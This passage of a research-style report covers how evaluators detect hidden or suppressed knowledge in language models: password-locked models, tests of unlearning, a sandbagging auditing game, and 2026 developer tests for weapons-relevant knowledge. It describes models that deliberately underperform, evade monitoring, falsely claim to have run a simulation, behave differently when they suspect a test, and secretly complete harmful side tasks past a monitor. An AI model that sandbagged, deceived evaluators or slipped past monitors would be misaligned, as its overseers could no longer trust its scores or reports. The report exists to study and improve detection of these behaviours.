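Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which used them too little or could not distinguish useful evidence from noise. The low scores for SAEs therefore reflect both the investigator's skill and what the SAEs detected. In a harder test, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that fixed output-only tests never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served.

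### Abilities locked behind a password

Training can also hide a whole ability, which directly lowers the model's benchmark score. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to solve problems well only if the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. An evaluator who did not know the password would see a low score and could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

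The team then fine-tuned the locked models, training them a little further on correct solutions to a few problems. They left out the password and tested the models on other problems. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single solution often restored most of the ability. MMLU took a few hundred solutions, perhaps because its answers are single letters, which contain little information and are easy to memorise.

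The training could not have taught the models the MMLU answers, because the test used different questions and the answers to 500 four-option training questions contain at most 1,000 bits of information. The models must have already had most of the knowledge, and the training mainly got them to use it. Training on one group of subjects usually restored performance on the others too, even when each group had its own password.

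Results were less reliable when the researchers had no correct solutions and could only mark the model's own attempts right or wrong. This training rewards correct answers, so the model must sometimes produce them. It failed on difficult mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never found a solution. The same problem would arise for the factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues' models never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts.

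Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their locks may be easier to undo than natural ones, because they added the locks at the end of training and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. To check this, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, although the total was still small.

### Restoring a fact or teaching it again

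Fine-tuning can reveal a fact the model already stores, but it can also teach the model a new one. The difference matters most for unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. The model's benchmark score on the targeted facts falls, but its weights may still contain them. One common check measures how quickly the model relearns the facts. The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how quickly a model that had lost the facts would learn them again.

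Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from an exact definition of removal. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) the weights afterwards and *Y* the answer to a question. Unlearning has removed the answer if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would have shown no predictable difference if the answer had been different. If an organisation was founded in 1948, for example, nothing in the weights should favour 1948 over 1949.

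Nobody can calculate whether a real model's weights still hold facts after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger tested for it indirectly. They chose facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided them at random into five groups. They applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). The retraining did not include the tested facts, so if the model could answer those questions again, its weights must still have held the answers after unlearning.

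They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model is given the same retraining, which cancels out any gain from practice with the question format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training. Most of that knowledge was still in the model, even though scores had dropped after unlearning.

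The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the retrained one scores 52.8%, which is 88% of the original score. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the original model scored 35 points above guessing and the retrained one 27.8 points, or 79% as much, which is still most of the knowledge.

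The conclusion depends on the retraining not having taught the tested facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years.

- **Facts the model never learned.** They gave the retraining to a model that had seen none of the birth years. Its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and picking the best of several training settings would account for some of the difference.
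- **Facts that were certainly still stored.** They taught the birth years to the first half of a model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to hide some of the years. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, but retraining on others brought it back to 83%.

Before retraining, both models would have scored close to guessing on a benchmark of these birth years. Afterwards, they were about 50 points apart.

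Deeb and Roger's test can still miss stored facts. When a model in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment had memorised only one biography of each invented person, training it on questions about half of the people did little to help it answer questions about the other half. The test would make it look as if the model had never learned the facts about that second group. Deeb and Roger also warn that the test could fail if a model hid each fact in a different place.

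They also note that linear probes do poorly on models treated with one popular unlearning method, which scrambles the hidden states for the targeted topics. Retraining those models still recovers the answers, because the weights contain the facts even though the hidden states that the probes read no longer do.

### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators worry that a model might score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

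One sandbagger, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer security puzzles. The red team gave two of the honest models odd behaviors, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

The blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using linear probes, and classified one model out of five correctly. It judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, and the only model it said it would be confident in deploying, Cedar, was in fact sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. These layers made it look far larger than it was, so the blue team expected more from it and mistook its real weakness for sandbagging.

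The blue team's probes, trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, did better than the team's final judgement. They gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues examined SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Some latents in the sandbagging models looked suspicious, including one described as acknowledging possible errors. However, on the same tests, the most active latent in the original, honest Llama concerned refusing unethical requests, which could have raised a false alarm.

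In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. It trained them on one correct solution to a task at a time, and the rise in Cedar's scores roughly made up for its earlier underperformance. The team identified Cedar as sandbagging and correctly judged one other model honest, but it lost confidence that Oak was sandbagging, so it classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try this method on Oak's puzzles, but later analysis showed that the method would have worked on them.

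A higher score after training does not prove that a model had hidden knowledge. One model with no deliberately hidden knowledge gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, training taught nearly every model to approach a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Oak shows how both effects can add up. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by 13 points, while training on one solution raised it by about 35. The password directly measures what Oak was concealing, so at most about a third of the gain from training came from removing the sandbagging. The rest was either ability that ordinary prompts had never brought out or something Oak learned from the example. Without the password, an auditor would have seen only the 35-point gain and might have overestimated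 the sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on a few correct solutions before testing them, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This training only has to bring out a model's full ability, whereas detection also has to avoid flagging honest models as sandbagging. The study used one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it is too small to give reliable detection rates.

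### How much planted secrets resemble ordinary knowledge

Planted secrets are probably easier to find than most obscure facts in several ways. They are narrow and recent, they affect many of the model's responses, and the training that adds them can leave unusually clear traces in the hidden states, as Cywiński's team found. The auditor also usually knows what kind of secret to look for, while an evaluator with an ordinary model may not think to ask about Volvo buses.

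In other ways they are harder, because researchers train these models to resist questioning and sometimes to imitate a weaker model closely. Nobody trains a model to hide the maker of the Volvo B58. Two of Deeb and Roger's three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate below 35% for birth years that the model had learned through fine-tuning, but none did so for knowledge from its original training. This suggests that planted facts are easier to remove, although Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

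Output-only methods did well here, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat all the output-based measures on ordinary factual questions. The difference may come from why the model doesn't give the answer. A model trained to keep a secret can still produce it, so a prompt that gets around this training is often enough. Gemma never produced the name "Volvo Buses", even though it had not been trained to withhold it, so getting past a refusal would not help.

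Success on planted secrets is good evidence that a method can find concealed information, but weaker evidence that it can find facts a model merely fails to recall. Testing the second ability would require large models whose original training data contained known, obscure facts a few times each, and which were never trained to hide them. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies come closest, but their models were small, and the evidence from inside those models came from a nearly linear classifier. Nobody has yet compared the logit lens, SAEs and output-only methods on large models of this kind.

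## How developers test for dangerous knowledge in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), the kind of safety document that accompanies each release, assesses whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. Because the second conclusion claims that an ability is absent, it could be wrong if anything keeps stored knowledge out of the model's answers.

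OpenAI had made the opposite kind of claim on 3 September, when it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on one test of exploiting software flaws and 42.4% on another. Successes are enough to show that a model has a capability, so Astra's failures on the second test don't count against the verdict. A claim that a model lacks a capability depends entirely on how its failures are interpreted.

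### What the biology tests measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the biology tests in detail. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model in biology. The table lists the automated tests.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
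| Multiple-choice virology questions with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Two long tasks on planning how to obtain a pathogen | 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences from a small dataset | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people in design, and above the 90th in prediction |
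| Predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Beat a specialised protein model using reasoning alone |

Anthropic uses the first three tests to assess whether a model can help with known weapons and the last two to assess whether it can help with new ones. The data for the last two are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Mythos 5.1 reached Anthropic's threshold for a notable result on four of the five tests, including both tests for new weapons. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient for its verdict. Its case that the model falls short of CB-2 rests mainly on evidence from people who worked with it.

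On any of these tests, a refusal would look the same as not knowing the answer. Anthropic therefore took several of the scores for known weapons from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Scores also depend on how the test is set up. On the older version of the virology questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' thinking settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test, according to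 the change log in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

Extra time and context can raise a score too. The RNA test normally allows two hours of tool use. In a second version, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its two-hour results were not the best it could do.

### The evidence that an ability is missing

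Experts in virology and in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the difference may reflect how each chemist questioned the model as much as the model's knowledge. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

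Anthropic also had its own science fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent. The fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information, so a less expert user might have concluded that the model knew less. This resembles the recall failures in WikiProfile, where models could state many facts only when the prompt supplied the right context.

In another exercise, the outside group Frontier Design paired five biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. With only five teams, this is weak evidence that the model can make up for much of an ordinary specialist's knowledge, and CB-2 concerns a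 far rarer kind of expert.

Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of recurring faults in the model's work. The model recombined published ideas but rarely produced new ones, and it built on weak plans instead of challenging them. It also sometimes misreported the findings of papers and gave estimates without indicating uncertainty. Better prompts and tools reduced these faults somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

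This is better evidence than a low benchmark score, because several groups questioned the model in different ways and met similar problems. But it only covers what those groups could get out of the model in a limited time. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", including for experts with a lot of experience using such models. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version its red teams used was more prone to these weaknesses than the released model, which modestly lowers its confidence in the verdict.

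The verdict was the same for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic does not explain how high a number would have changed its conclusion.

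Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 during 2026. It used to cover models that could significantly help people develop new weapons. As Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8*, it now covers only models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, which he considers strictly harder to reach. A model judged below CB-2 could therefore have more dangerous knowledge under the new definition than under the old one.

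Neither company relies on its capability verdict alone. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1, and in cybersecurity it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the Critical level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These precautions limit the harm if a verdict is wrong, but they do not measure how much knowledge the tests may have missed.

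### Where internal readouts come in

All of Anthropic's biology tests score behaviour. Anthropic did examine Mythos 5.1's hidden states, but for a separate assessment of the model's motives and honesty. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in words the hidden state at one token. An investigator built on Claude then looked for descriptions that differed from what the model had written or went beyond it.

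In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example" and as a conversation under evaluation. In another case, the model claimed to have run a simulation, and the tool reported that it "never actually ran it in the session". The second readout added little, because the model could not run code in that session and anyone could have worked out from the transcript that the claim was false. The first is more informative but harder to check.

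Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The findings therefore don't show how often the tool would miss something in an ordinary transcript, and a claim that something is absent would depend on that rate.

For the capability tests, Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) only in the text of transcripts. A language model graded 500 transcripts from the tests on known weapons and 300 from cyber tests, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the 500 transcripts were chosen at random and the grader recognises sandbagging when it occurs, finding none means the true share is below about 0.6% at 95% confidence. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticised a similar check on an earlier model because it relied on the model revealing its intentions in its visible thinking. He reports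 that Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra weaken that assumption. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being caught, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's monitors read the model's written thinking, not its hidden states. OpenAI emphasised that its researchers had pushed Astra to do this, so the result shows that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to. The result doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating, since underperforming would only make a model look less capable than it is.

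Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) notes as one limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

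Internal methods could help test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated lowers its capability score. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a biology knowledge test in a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If a model's score rises when researchers suppress those representations, it was probably withholding knowledge. An unchanged score is less informative, because the edit may have missed part of what the model uses to recognise a test.

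Google DeepMind has published less. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes its report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, as a brief overview and says the company withheld the results of many tests. He found that Anthropic also withheld results in several parts of its much longer document. When a developer withholds results, outsiders cannot check how hard it tried to bring out dangerous knowledge or what kind of evidence supports its verdict.

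### What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic notes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Frontier Design and METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving responses, and used five tasks. It examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and did not try to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation provides some independent evidence about AI research, but none about weapons knowledge.

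The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks more of the developers that sign it. They agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or training that bring out what a model can do, and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Their methods should at least match what a realistic attacker could do. Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, which can include its internals where appropriate. Under its compliance framework, which covers the code, Anthropic lets outside evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Removing that training addresses refusals, but it does not give evaluators access to hidden states or let them train the model themselves.

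### Internal access or better behavioural tests

One argument for internal access is that some failures don't show in a model's text. An evaluator who sees only Astra's answers and reasoning may be unable to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming or lacks the ability. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also identified some correct answers that the model they tested never produced, so a few more prompts would probably not have elicited them. Access to the weights also lets evaluators fine-tune a model, which recovered most of the supposedly unlearned facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

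Fine-tuning is still a behavioural test, because developers judge the model by the answers it gives afterwards. Readouts of hidden states are harder to validate. Both SAEs and probes have missed knowledge that models had, so a readout that finds nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. Simple methods that use only the model's outputs also usually matched or beat internal tools at finding planted secrets.

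Developers can also improve behavioural tests with little effort, as Anthropic did with one of its own. The company had models do an ordinary job on a Linux machine while secretly completing a harmful side task as a monitor watched. It then used an automated search to find prompts that made the models better at completing the side task unnoticed. Success rose markedly for every model but one, and most of all for Mythos 5.1, which succeeded in about 22% of attempts with its thinking switched off. Anthropic could score each attempt from the model's behaviour, without interpreting its hidden states. It describes no comparable search for its biology tests.

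The choice also depends on who would try to extract the knowledge. An attacker who can only send prompts gains nothing from a fact that no prompt can retrieve, so tests at least as strong as the attacker's methods address the immediate risk. Prompt-only tests are less reassuring if attackers can obtain the weights and fine-tune the model, and their results become outdated as methods for retrieving knowledge improve. For example, tests run without thinking would have missed many of the facts that models in the WikiProfile study recalled with thinking.

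Internal readouts could be useful even if nobody can yet rely on them to rule out dangerous knowledge. Evaluators could test harder where a readout looks suspicious, and a false alarm would only mean some extra work. Anthropic could try this now by running its existing autoencoder on the 500 weapons-test transcripts that it checked only as text.
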